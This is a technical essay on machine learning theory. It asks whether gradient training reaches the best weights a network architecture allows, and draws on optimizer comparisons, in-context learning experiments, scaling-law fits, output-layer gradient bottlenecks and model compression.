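To illustrate how an optimizer can favour some solutions over others, Pascanu and colleagues use a method called power-propagation. In a simple version, we replace each weight $\theta$ by $\phi|\phi|$ and train $\phi$. Every value of $\theta$ is still available, so the feasible set is the same. But gradient flow now gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -4\,|\theta|\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

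For the same slope, a weight of 0.01 changes a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1. Many small weights therefore stay small, so training tends towards sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an optimizer could scale its steps in this way without rewriting the network.

Under this rule, a weight can approach zero but never cross it. In the one-unit network described earlier, ordinary gradient flow starting from $a = -0.5$, $w = 1$ reaches the optimum by moving $a$ through zero. Under this rule, $a$ stays negative, so the loss never falls below 1, twice the best achievable value.

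The optimizer Muon breaks the update for each weight matrix into perpendicular directions and gives them all the same strength, so the network learns strong and weak patterns at the same time. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to learn the strongest pattern first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with a simplified Muon on a task with seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items. Training covered 14 of the 49 format combinations, and both networks fitted these perfectly. The network trained with gradient descent also got the other 35 right, because it had learned one shared representation of the four items. The simplified Muon network had memorised the 14 combinations and did poorly on the rest.

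If only the 14 combinations count, neither network has a training gap. The optimizers reached different solutions that tie for the lowest loss, so knowing that a network is bounded-optimal would not tell us whether it uses a shared representation.

Full Muon behaved similarly on a small transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, while the one trained with Muon did badly at this.

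Muon can do better on other data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position gave away the label, and then tested them on images without the pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it learned the shapes of the digits first, but when the pixel was bright, gradient descent relied on it and Muon did better. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports an advantage on rare associations, as expected of an optimizer that also learns weak patterns, and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) makes a broader claim in its favour.

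*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) tuned Adam and Muon separately and trained four seeds with each. Muon did better than Adam at classifying three-dimensional shapes with all three architectures tested, about as well on a peptide dataset, and worse on ZINC, another molecular dataset. These results suggest that Adam left a training gap on the shapes and Muon left one on ZINC, but test scores from four runs are only a rough guide to the loss.

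The ranking can also depend on when training stops. In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), Muon quickly passed 90% test accuracy on handwritten digits, but Adam later overtook it.

Speed doesn't explain every difference between optimizers. Pascanu and colleagues trained a network on one pair of digits after another, using either Adam or Shampoo, which partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the slopes of others. With Adam, the network did well only on the last pair, and smaller steps didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

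### Procedures that fail together

When different procedures reach the same loss, they may all have found the optimum or they may share a limitation. They share one on parities, because the variance bound on gradients holds at any weights, regardless of the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent, Adam, Muon and Shampoo compute updates differently from the same gradients. On a parity of 15 out of 30 bits, all four would probably stay at chance, so comparing their losses would not reveal a training gap even if the network's best weights make no errors.

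A two-layer network can learn to multiply, but researchers found this only by using a training procedure that supplied the intermediate steps. Under standard training, two-layer and twelve-layer networks both got about 1% of products right, which could likewise have misled researchers into thinking the architecture was the limit.

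## Trained sequence models compared with the best predictor of their depth

Comparing a trained network with theory can sometimes establish that training reached the optimum, which comparing training runs can't do. Researchers choose a task whose Bayes-optimal predictor they can calculate, and work out how limited depth or the parallel form of attention should change it. They then train a transformer and compare its outputs and activations with both the original and the modified predictor. Close matches in such studies are the main evidence that trained networks are the best their architectures allow.

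With squared error, a match with the Bayes-optimal predictor $f^*$ has a precise meaning. Since $f^*$ returns the average correct answer for each input,

$$L(\theta_T) - L_{\text{Bayes}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(N_{\theta_T}(x) - f^*(x))^2\big].$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the two gaps, so if the outputs nearly match $f^*$, both gaps are small. A match with a constrained predictor is weaker evidence, unless someone has proved that no other weights do better.

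### Regression at different depths

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with one to 16 layers on the regression prompts described earlier. The inputs had eight dimensions, each prompt had 40 examples, and at first the data had no noise. These models have softmax attention and nonlinear hidden units, so the one-layer proof for linear self-attention doesn't cover them.

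The best model had 16 layers. At almost every prompt length, the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 per dimension. Least squares is Bayes-optimal here even when there are too few examples to determine $w$. For instance, if the only example in two dimensions is $x = (1, 1)$ with the answer 2, any $w$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits. Least squares gives the shortest, $(1, 1)$, which is also the average of the candidates under a normal distribution centred on zero. So at those prompt lengths the two gaps together came to less than 1% of the loss from predicting zero every time, which is 1 per dimension.

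When the answers contain noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on large weights. The optimal penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the entries of $w$. At every noise level, the transformer's outputs were closest to ridge regression with this penalty.

Shallow and narrow models fell short of least squares. On noiseless prompts with fewer than eight examples, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares. A width of about 16 was enough to come close to ridge-like predictions on eight-dimensional problems, and a width of about 32 was enough on sixteen-dimensional ones.

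This is good evidence that capacity affects which predictor a transformer learns, but it doesn't establish that the shallow models were bounded-optimal. Akyürek and colleagues note that the one-layer models did not match the gradient step well in absolute terms. Ridge regression isn't Bayes-optimal without noise, and nobody has proved that it is the best predictor two to four layers can compute. The paper's hand-built construction for one gradient step on a single example chains nine operations and uses a layer for each, so it doesn't describe the best weights for one layer.

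The reference predictors also didn't include one that takes several gradient steps on the whole prompt, which can give results similar to ridge regression. Suppose the average squared input is 1 along one direction and 0.25 along another. Three gradient steps of size 0.5 recover 88% of $w$ along the first direction and 33% along the second. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.3 per example recovers 77% and 45%. Both shrink the weaker direction more, so a model that is closest to ridge regression may be taking a few gradient steps.

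Gradient steps may also be too weak a standard. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth and the small networks between attention layers allow a much richer class of algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent. But its theory replaces softmax attention with a simpler pooling operation, so it doesn't give the best predictor for these transformers.

In a four-dimensional version of the task, Akyürek and colleagues also trained small readout networks on the activations. The readouts recovered $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, at around layer 7, and the least-squares $w$ at around layer 12. Readouts with a hidden layer did better than linear ones. The trained network therefore seems to compute similar quantities to the hand-built weights but represent them differently, since the hand-built weights store both as plain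 vector entries.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A second group of studies uses a task that seems badly suited to attention, based on a process called Mess3. A hidden state takes one of three values, and at each step it moves to each of the other two with probability $r$. The process then emits one of three symbols, the state's own with probability $q$ and each of the others with probability $(1-q)/2$.

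The Bayes-optimal predictor keeps a belief, which consists of a probability for each state. Before each new symbol, it allows for a possible move, which changes every probability $p$ to

$$\tfrac13 + (1 - 3r)\left(p - \tfrac13\right).$$

It then multiplies each probability by the chance that the state emits the observed symbol, and rescales the results to sum to one. With $q = 0.6$ and $r = 0.15$, a first symbol 0 raises the probability of state 0 from 0.333 to 0.6. A second raises it to 0.735, and a long run of 0s brings it to 0.818.

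*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that trained transformers represent such beliefs linearly in their activations. But each belief depends on the previous one, while an attention layer adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, propose that the layer treats each symbol as if it were the only one:

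$$b_d = \tfrac13 + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} (1-3r)^n \left(P(\text{state} \mid z_{d-n}) - \tfrac13\right).$$

Here $z_{d-n}$ is the symbol $n$ steps back, and $P(\text{state} \mid z)$ is the belief after seeing only $z$. Two 0s now give 0.747 instead of 0.735, and a long run of 0s gives 0.926 instead of 0.818. The small ReLU network after the attention layer would have to correct the difference.

They trained one-layer transformers with 64-entry vectors for many values of $q$ and $r$, each on about 15 million symbols. After attention, the activations formed a fractal pattern close to that of the constrained update and unlike that of the Bayesian beliefs. After the ReLU network, they matched the Bayesian beliefs. The match with the constrained update was close for $q$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside this range. The constrained beliefs lie in a plane, and with $q = 0.6$ and $r =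 0.15$ a plane captured 89% of the variance of the activations after attention.

The constrained update describes the trained attention layer well, but Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive it by minimizing a loss. They observed that the attention share falls by a factor of about $1 - 3r$ per step back and then proposed an equation with that factor, so the decay is not an independent test of the equation. Their further predictions are better tests. They correctly predicted that value vectors for the same symbol would be parallel and that their lengths would vary inversely with certain attention shares. The predicted embeddings had the wrong sign at the first two positions, which they could not explain.

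A derivation that began with the loss could have given a different factor. Neighbouring symbols carry overlapping evidence about the state, and the constrained update counts the overlap twice. With $q = 0.6$ and $r = 0.15$, the additive predictor with the lowest squared error multiplies the contribution by about 0.47 per step back, whereas the constrained update and the trained attention use about 0.55. The constrained update's error is less than 1% higher, so a nearly optimal loss doesn't determine the mechanism. (Neither factor need be best for the whole transformer, because the ReLU network can correct the sum.)

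The double counting gets much worse when symbols are more informative and moves are rarer. At $q = 0.85$ and $r = 0.05$, two 0s in a row give state 0 a "probability" of 1.29. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses these values in a follow-up experiment on how such representations change with scale. It also notes that in the 2024 study the beliefs were less strongly encoded at some checkpoints midway through training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the representation.

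Varying the number of heads tests more directly whether the architecture explains the solution. If $r$ is above ⅓, the factor $1 - 3r$ is negative, so the contributions alternate in sign. At $r = 0.5$, for example, the state always moves, so a 0 one step back is evidence against state 0 now, and the contributions are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. Attention shares can't be negative, so one head can't produce this sum. In the experiments, one-head transformers did worse in such cases, while two-head transformers learned the predicted pattern, in which one head provides the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

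That supports the constrained update but doesn't prove that one head is too few, because positive shares can still preserve the information. For sequences of length two, weights of 1 and 0.5 give a different sum for each of the nine possible sequences, and a wide enough ReLU network could map each sum to the right prediction. The one-head model's loss may therefore include a training gap as well as a capacity gap.

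A transformer can also match outputs on short sequences without having learned a general update. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a test that could detect this. Each sequence comes from a new process with five states and five symbols, and the transformer is trained on 20 predictions per sequence, then evaluated on other lengths. It should fail on longer sequences if it has memorised a computation for 20 positions instead of learning a general update. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for the same kind of beliefs in large language models.

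### Learning the task list or the task

In the regression experiments so far, every prompt had a new $w$. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew $w$ from a fixed list of $M$ random vectors. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this distribution memorises the list and averages its vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. Ridge regression is best only if $w$ can be any vector.

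For example, suppose that $w$ is a single number, the list contains only 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the memorising predictor estimates $w$ at 0.96 and ridge regression estimates it at 0.4. On a new task with $w = 0.5$, the ridge estimate is much closer.

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on eight-dimensional problems, with 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's loss closely tracked that of the memorising predictor, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its outputs moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

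Training on more sequences per task brought the outputs closer to the memorising predictor's when the number of tasks was below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and closer to ridge regression's when it was above. This happened above the threshold even though a memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

The list is still useful when it contains $2^{15}$ vectors. On average, 15 examples carry more than 21 bits of information about $w$, and picking one of $2^{15}$ vectors takes only 15 bits. By the end of the prompt, the memorising predictor can usually identify $w$ almost exactly, while ridge regression still has a sizeable error. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression therefore has a noticeably higher loss than the Bayes predictor on its own training distribution.

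It is unclear how much of this is a training gap. Storage alone doesn't rule out memorising the list, since its $2^{15}$ (32,768) vectors contain about 262,000 numbers and a transformer of this size with the usual proportions has about 1.6 million weights. But the predictor also has to compare the examples with every vector, and the transformer has only about 4,100 hidden units in its feedforward layers, so it may not be able to express the comparison accurately.

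The experiments give mixed evidence on whether capacity or training limits how many tasks a transformer memorises. In a smaller transformer, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, more layers or wider vectors raised the threshold, as one would expect if capacity were the limit. In the larger transformer, wider vectors had no effect. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold without changing the architecture. Transformers trained on many tasks also ended up in the same basin of the loss as those trained on unlimited tasks, while high barriers separated that basin from transformers trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks. If weights that memorise a long list of tasks exist, training may not reach their basin.

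### A trade-off between loss and complexity

The outputs of these transformers depend on the number of tasks and the length of training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict this dependence with a formula. They treat the transformer as a learner that weighs a memorising predictor against a generalising one. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

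$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

$N$ is the amount of training, and the two values of $L$ are the predictors' average losses on the training tasks. The two values of $K$ are the predictors' complexities, measured by how many bits each one's code and data take up after compression. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the factor $\gamma$ are fitted to the transformer's outputs. The predicted output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

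Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't need to store a list. As $N$ grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss eventually outweighs its complexity. A longer list delays this crossover because it is more complex to store and reduces the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving the advantage makes the crossover come 16 times later.

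They tested the formula on regression, on classifying items, and on predicting draws from urns with unknown mixtures of balls. They varied network width, prompt length and the dimension of the task, and trained 11 transformers for each of 72 combinations. They fitted the formula's three parameters on some conditions and used them to predict the rest. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for regression. Agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

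These fits are impressive for a formula with three parameters, and it also correctly predicted that the crossover time grows faster than the number of tasks. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two candidate predictors because earlier transformers had behaved like them, and the parameters have to be fitted to trained transformers. In three classification conditions, they also multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five because the original measure did not capture how readily transformers memorised short lists.

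The formula also doesn't describe the bounded-optimal weights, which don't depend on $N$. It penalises complexity, although the loss doesn't. With a constant learning rate, transformers often stopped moving towards the memorising predictor earlier than the formula predicted. Lowering the learning rate during training could remove this discrepancy, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. The architecture and data were the same, so the difference must come from training.

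Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that long training above the threshold only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression experiments, the transformer got closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, and it approached the memorising predictor faster. But the examples they name have 256 and 512 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of at least 2,048 tasks. Thresholds depend on the model, so this doesn't settle whether a transformer trained above its threshold would eventually end up closer to the memorising predictor.

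The two studies also differ on how timing depends on the number of tasks, $M$. In the smaller transformer of Raventós and colleagues, the training time at which outputs were closest to ridge regression grew as $M^{0.47}$, so with 16 times as many tasks it came less than four times as late. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, the time of the crossover grew more than in proportion to $M$. These are different moments in training on different tasks, so both results can be right, but the first can't be used to check the second.

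Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, find a similar trade-off with a different method. They measure the complexity of the trained weights themselves, using the local learning coefficient. When trained on an intermediate number of tasks, their transformers first behaved like ridge regression and then specialised to those tasks.

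### Strategies that appear and disappear

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a similar change on images. Their 12-layer transformer received eight labelled handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class kept its label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels of all 1,600 classes in its weights.

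To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues tested the network on prompts that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes, so that only copying could beat 50% accuracy. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and saw no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million steps.

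Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. More classes slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The wiring, data and loss were the same before and after the decline, and so were the bounded-optimal weights. Predicting the network's strategy from those weights would therefore have failed either around the peak, if they store the labels, or later, if they copy them. The relabelled prompts never occurred in training, so the training loss doesn't directly determine how the network should respond to them.

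Even the final strategy may be one that researchers would not have listed in advance. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that training on a task of this kind ends with a hybrid strategy that combines labels stored in the weights with information from the prompt. It also finds that the strategies can help each other develop, which may explain why copying appears at all when another strategy eventually replaces it. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the two predictors only compete.

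## What large language models show

Nobody knows the best weights of a large language model or how low their loss would be, so the evidence about its training gap is indirect. Much of it starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. To their final losses they fitted

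$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. They interpret $E$ as the Bayes loss, the second term as what is here called the capacity gap, and the third as the cost of taking a limited number of gradient steps on limited data. If they are right, fitting this formula to trained models reveals both gaps.

### The terms for one model

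Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original data points from a published chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again. For Chinchilla, the constants give these terms in nats per token:

| Fit | $E$ | $A/N^\alpha$ | $B/D^\beta$ | Total |
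|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The Chinchilla paper rounds $\beta$ to 0.28, but the value in its source files is 0.2849. With more than a trillion tokens, that rounding inflates the data term by 15%. The refit differs from the unrounded constants mainly because the original optimizer stopped too early, as one of the original authors later confirmed. So even a fit of five constants had an optimization error. The refit implies that training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, makes the best use of computing power, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

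The size term is near 0.08 in all three rows. But $E$, the baseline from which the gaps are measured, is 0.12 higher in the third row than in the second, which is more than the whole size term.

### What the size term hides

The more serious problem is that every data point comes from a trained model. As $D$ grows, the formula approaches $E + A/N^\alpha$, the loss that this way of training would reach with unlimited data, but the best weights for a model with $N$ parameters may have a lower loss.

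Suppose that training can at best bring a network to the loss that the best weights would give a network a tenth of its size. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's true capacity gap would then be 0.037, and another 0.045 would be a training gap that no amount of data could remove. Their sum, 0.081, would follow exactly the same power law as before, so a fit to trained models couldn't distinguish this case from one in which training finds the best weights. A shortfall of the same size in every model would be even harder to notice, because it would be included in the fitted value of $E$.

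Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the shortfall from training depends only on $D$ and vanishes as $D$ grows. They base this on convergence rates for stochastic gradient methods, which aren't guaranteed to find a global minimum of a neural network's loss.

The formula does give a lower bound on the training gap. If more data would bring the same architecture's loss down to $E + A/N^\alpha$, Chinchilla's training gap is at least the data term, about 0.08 in the refit. This bound relies on extrapolating to unlimited data, but extrapolating to only ten times as many tokens still gives a gap of at least 0.04.

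Recent work has changed both the formula and how researchers fit it, but the data still come from trained models. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) first selects the training settings with the lowest loss for each pair of $N$ and $D$. This removes some of the shortfall from poor tuning, but only as much as the settings tried allow. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data with separate terms for width and depth, which suits the present question better because width and depth are part of the architecture. *Skaling* (2026) lets $N$ and $D$ interact instead of adding separate terms. On one dataset, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the additive formula's. If the two interact, how much limited data raises the loss depends on the model's size, and a single data term for all sizes is wrong.

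The constants are also poorly determined. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative constants that match four published datasets, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, at least as well as the standard fitting method does. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the alternatives gave estimates of the computing needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread is due to imperfect fitting, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

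### The way back through the output layer

A lasting shortfall would need a cause, and Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, propose one that would affect every standard language model. The last layer multiplies a vector $h$ of $d$ entries by a matrix $W$ to get $V$ scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into a list of probabilities, $p$. If $e$ is the list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the gradient of the loss is

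$$p - e \ \text{ for the scores}, \qquad W^\top (p - e) \ \text{ for } h.$$

All the earlier layers learn from the second expression, which has only $d$ entries. In a small model with $d = 576$ and $V = 49{,}152$, backpropagation discards at least 48,576 of the 49,152 dimensions.

Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient disappears in five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3). The lost part has 95 to 99% of the length of the whole gradient. The surviving part is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem it has between 14 and 31% of the original length, rather than 1 to 5%. A random matrix loses about as much; for the small model above, a random $W$ would lose 99.4%.

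They also prove that training steps can't follow the ideal direction, which is the change in scores that would lower the loss fastest if every score could move independently. The scores form a table with one row for each context in the training data. To first order, one gradient step changes this table by a matrix of rank at most $2d$, with $d$ from the change in $W$ and $d$ from the changes in the vectors $h$. The ideal change is a matrix whose rank is typically close to $V$. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions capture 70% of that matrix, but capturing nearly all of it takes up to 30,000.

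Despite this compression, backpropagation still gives the exact slope of the loss for every weight. No small change in $h$ could act on the part that is lost, and scores that could all move independently would require a different model. The lost part also still trains $W$. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the compression does harm.

### Speed and final loss

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same six-layer backbone and about two billion parameters. They replaced $W$ with a product of two thinner matrices, which limits the gradient for $h$ to $r$ dimensions, with $r$ between 32 and 4,096. The model with $r = 4{,}096$ took about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with $r = 32$ had after 11 billion, so it learned 16 times as fast. After 11 billion tokens, the model with $r = 4{,}096$ averaged 50.8 on six benchmarks, compared with 42.0 for the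 model with $r = 32$.

The sixteenfold difference is in speed. The final scores are harder to interpret because a smaller $r$ also limits which score patterns the model can produce. The eight architectures therefore have different best losses, and part of the difference in final scores may come from capacity. The runs were also short, at about 5.5 tokens per parameter, so it is hard to say where each model would have ended up.

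Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the output layer raised the loss by 0.18. Halving only the rank of the gradient sent back from that layer raised the loss by 0.06. The second comparison keeps the architecture fixed, so 0.06 is a lower bound on a training gap, but Murugan created that gap by removing gradient directions that normally pass through the layer. Attempts to send the missing part of the gradient back by other routes didn't beat well-tuned ordinary training, and Godey and Artzi's attempts at a fix also slowed learning. However, an untried route might work better, and results from a model a thousand times smaller may not hold for large ones.

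### A language with one rule

Godey and Artzi invented a language, SpamLang, to create a case where capacity can't be the explanation. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to repeat the last symbol.

A transformer can express this for any vocabulary size. If each symbol's row of $W$ has its own direction and $h$ is a large multiple of the current symbol's row, that symbol gets the highest score, and the loss tends to zero as the multiple grows. Godey and Artzi's proof uses directions on a circle, which would require extreme numerical precision for 131,072 symbols. But their networks had $d = 576$, and random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With random rows of length 1, a multiple of 30 is enough for a loss below 0.0001.

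The networks learned small vocabularies easily. With 131,072 symbols, they did not converge properly within 41 million tokens at any of the learning rates tried. Almost all of the remaining loss was therefore a training gap, although the runs lasted only 5,000 steps and longer training might succeed.

Murugan offers another explanation. Since all 64 tokens in a sequence are the same, 41 million tokens amount to fewer than five sequences per symbol at the largest vocabulary. In a simple network that had to map each symbol to a different one, 128 sequences of length 1 per symbol gave perfect accuracy. Two sequences of length 64, which contain just as many tokens, gave 27%. (This may overstate the problem for SpamLang, because a network has to learn an arbitrary mapping symbol by symbol, while repetition is one general rule.)

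Even if Murugan is right, missing information didn't cause the failure. With almost five sequences per symbol, less than 1% of symbols would be absent from training by chance. The network got too few updates for each symbol, so the failure is still one of optimization, but it may have little to do with the compressed gradient.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds a second output layer, which picks an earlier position in the text and predicts the token there. Models with this copy head solve SpamLang even with 512,000 symbols, where the standard model gets 34% right. But copying also works for symbols a model has never seen, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

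In a more informative experiment, on ordinary text, a standard model with 135 million parameters ended with a loss of 2.794, and the copy head lowered it to 2.763. When Godey and Artzi kept the copy head but stopped its gradient from reaching the layers below, the loss was 2.786, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the extra gradient. The copy head brought no improvement in models with a vocabulary of 257 bytes and $d = 576$, where the output layer needn't discard anything. That fits the gradient explanation, though copying single bytes may just be less useful. Each result comes from one seed.

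The two models with a copy head have the same architecture, so blocking the gradient left a training gap of at least 0.023. This doesn't carry over to the standard architecture, which has no copy head. There is a hint that it might, because larger models with the copy head also better predicted tokens that they were unlikely to copy, which suggests that the layers below had learned more. Someone could test this by removing the copy head from a finished model and evaluating what remains. If it beat a standard model trained on the same text, the standard model would have a proven training gap. (The opposite result would prove little, since the remaining layers may have come to rely on the copy head.)

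### Newer models of the same size

Small language models have improved greatly, which could mean that earlier ones had much worse weights than they could have had. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures the improvement by capability density, which is the estimated number of parameters a model from a reference series would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the number the given model has. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), density doubled about every 3.3 months in a fit to 29 open models.

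The original paper attributes such gains to better data, algorithms and architecture, and notes that these improvements reduce the loss at a given size. If the size term in the scaling law were the capacity gap, a better algorithm couldn't reduce it without a change of architecture.

But comparing models gives a lower bound on the training gap only if the architecture and the task stay the same, and across generations of models they usually don't. The copy head, for example, adds only 0.5% more parameters to a model with 1.7 billion, yet it lowers the loss, so it would raise measured density by changing the architecture. Developers also choose training data that suit popular benchmarks. A model trained on more mathematics may do better on a mathematics test without being any closer to the best weights for the older model's mix of text. If test questions have leaked into the training data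 (contamination), a higher score may only reflect memorised answers.

Longer training also accounts for some of the improvement. By the refitted scaling law, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens would match a 29-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Its density would be four times that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The longer training does narrow the training gap, but by using a hundred times more data rather than a better method.

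Progress also depends on what the test measures. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts, such as the year an institution was founded, which a model has to store because it can't work them out. Across 100 open-weight models, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts 1.29 points. Li accepts that reasoning skills fit into ever fewer parameters. But in the popular example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023, which implies that capability per parameter doubles only about every 11 months.

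The flat trend for facts may mean that training already fills the available capacity, or that every developer's training shares the same limitation, as gradient methods do on parities. Li's selection of questions may also flatten the trend a little, because it excludes questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Some of those could have been questions that a newer small model answered correctly and an older large one did not.

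### Deleting and rounding weights

Developers often compress a finished model by setting some of its weights to zero (pruning) or by storing all of them with fewer bits (quantization). If the loss hardly changes, the deleted weights or bits were contributing little. But unused capacity implies that training fell short of the best the network could do only if better weights would have used that capacity.

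Two-bit PARITY illustrates both possibilities. A network with three hidden units can compute it with two and ignore the third, so pruning the third changes nothing. There is no training gap because the loss is already zero. If a network has only two hidden units and the second is a copy of the first, deleting the copy and doubling the first unit's output weight leaves the function unchanged. One unit can't get the loss below 1/6 and two can reach zero, so this network has a training gap of at least 1/6.

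Language models are probably closer to the second case, since larger ones keep predicting text better. Suppose someone could delete half of Chinchilla's weights without raising its loss. By the refitted formula, an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would have a loss 0.022 higher. That difference wouldn't measure a training gap in the smaller model, because the pruned network's pattern of zeros carries up to about 70 billion bits of information that a dense network with 35 billion weights doesn't have. A cleaner test would be to train the deleted weights again, starting from zero. If the full network then reached a lower loss than before, the original had a training gap, although the extra training alone might have lowered the loss as much.

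Quantization is harder to interpret. With $P$ weights, rounding from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible programs from $2^{16P}$ to $2^{4P}$. The excluded programs may include a better one, but most of them may compute nearly the same functions as those that remain. Rounding also changes every weight slightly, so a model that tolerates it is probably in a flat minimum. For long inputs, Hahn and Rofin's results link flat minima to functions that don't depend strongly on every input bit. It isn't known whether the best predictor of text would need a sharper minimum.

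Estimates of how much a network can store have the same weakness as the size term. Li cites studies that estimate two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, an eighth to a quarter of the bits in a 16-bit weight. These studies measured networks after gradient training, so the remaining bits may be unable to store facts under any setting of the weights, or training may have failed to use them.

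## Counting training as one of the constraints

If a network has a training gap, its behavior is not the best its architecture allows, so we can't explain the behavior that way. We can either give up this kind of explanation or count training as one of the constraints. Psychologists who explain people's behavior as the best use of limited brains have the same problem, since nobody has shown that evolution and learning find the best program a brain could run.

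### How people would have found the optimum

These psychologists call their method resource-rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\big),$$

where $H_B$ contains the strategies that a brain $B$ can carry out, $u$ is the value of the resulting decision, and the cost covers the time and mental effort the strategy uses up. For example, someone who wants to win at least \$5 and can choose among seven gambles may take the second without looking at the other five, because all its outcomes pay more than \$5. Another gamble might pay better, but finding it takes effort.

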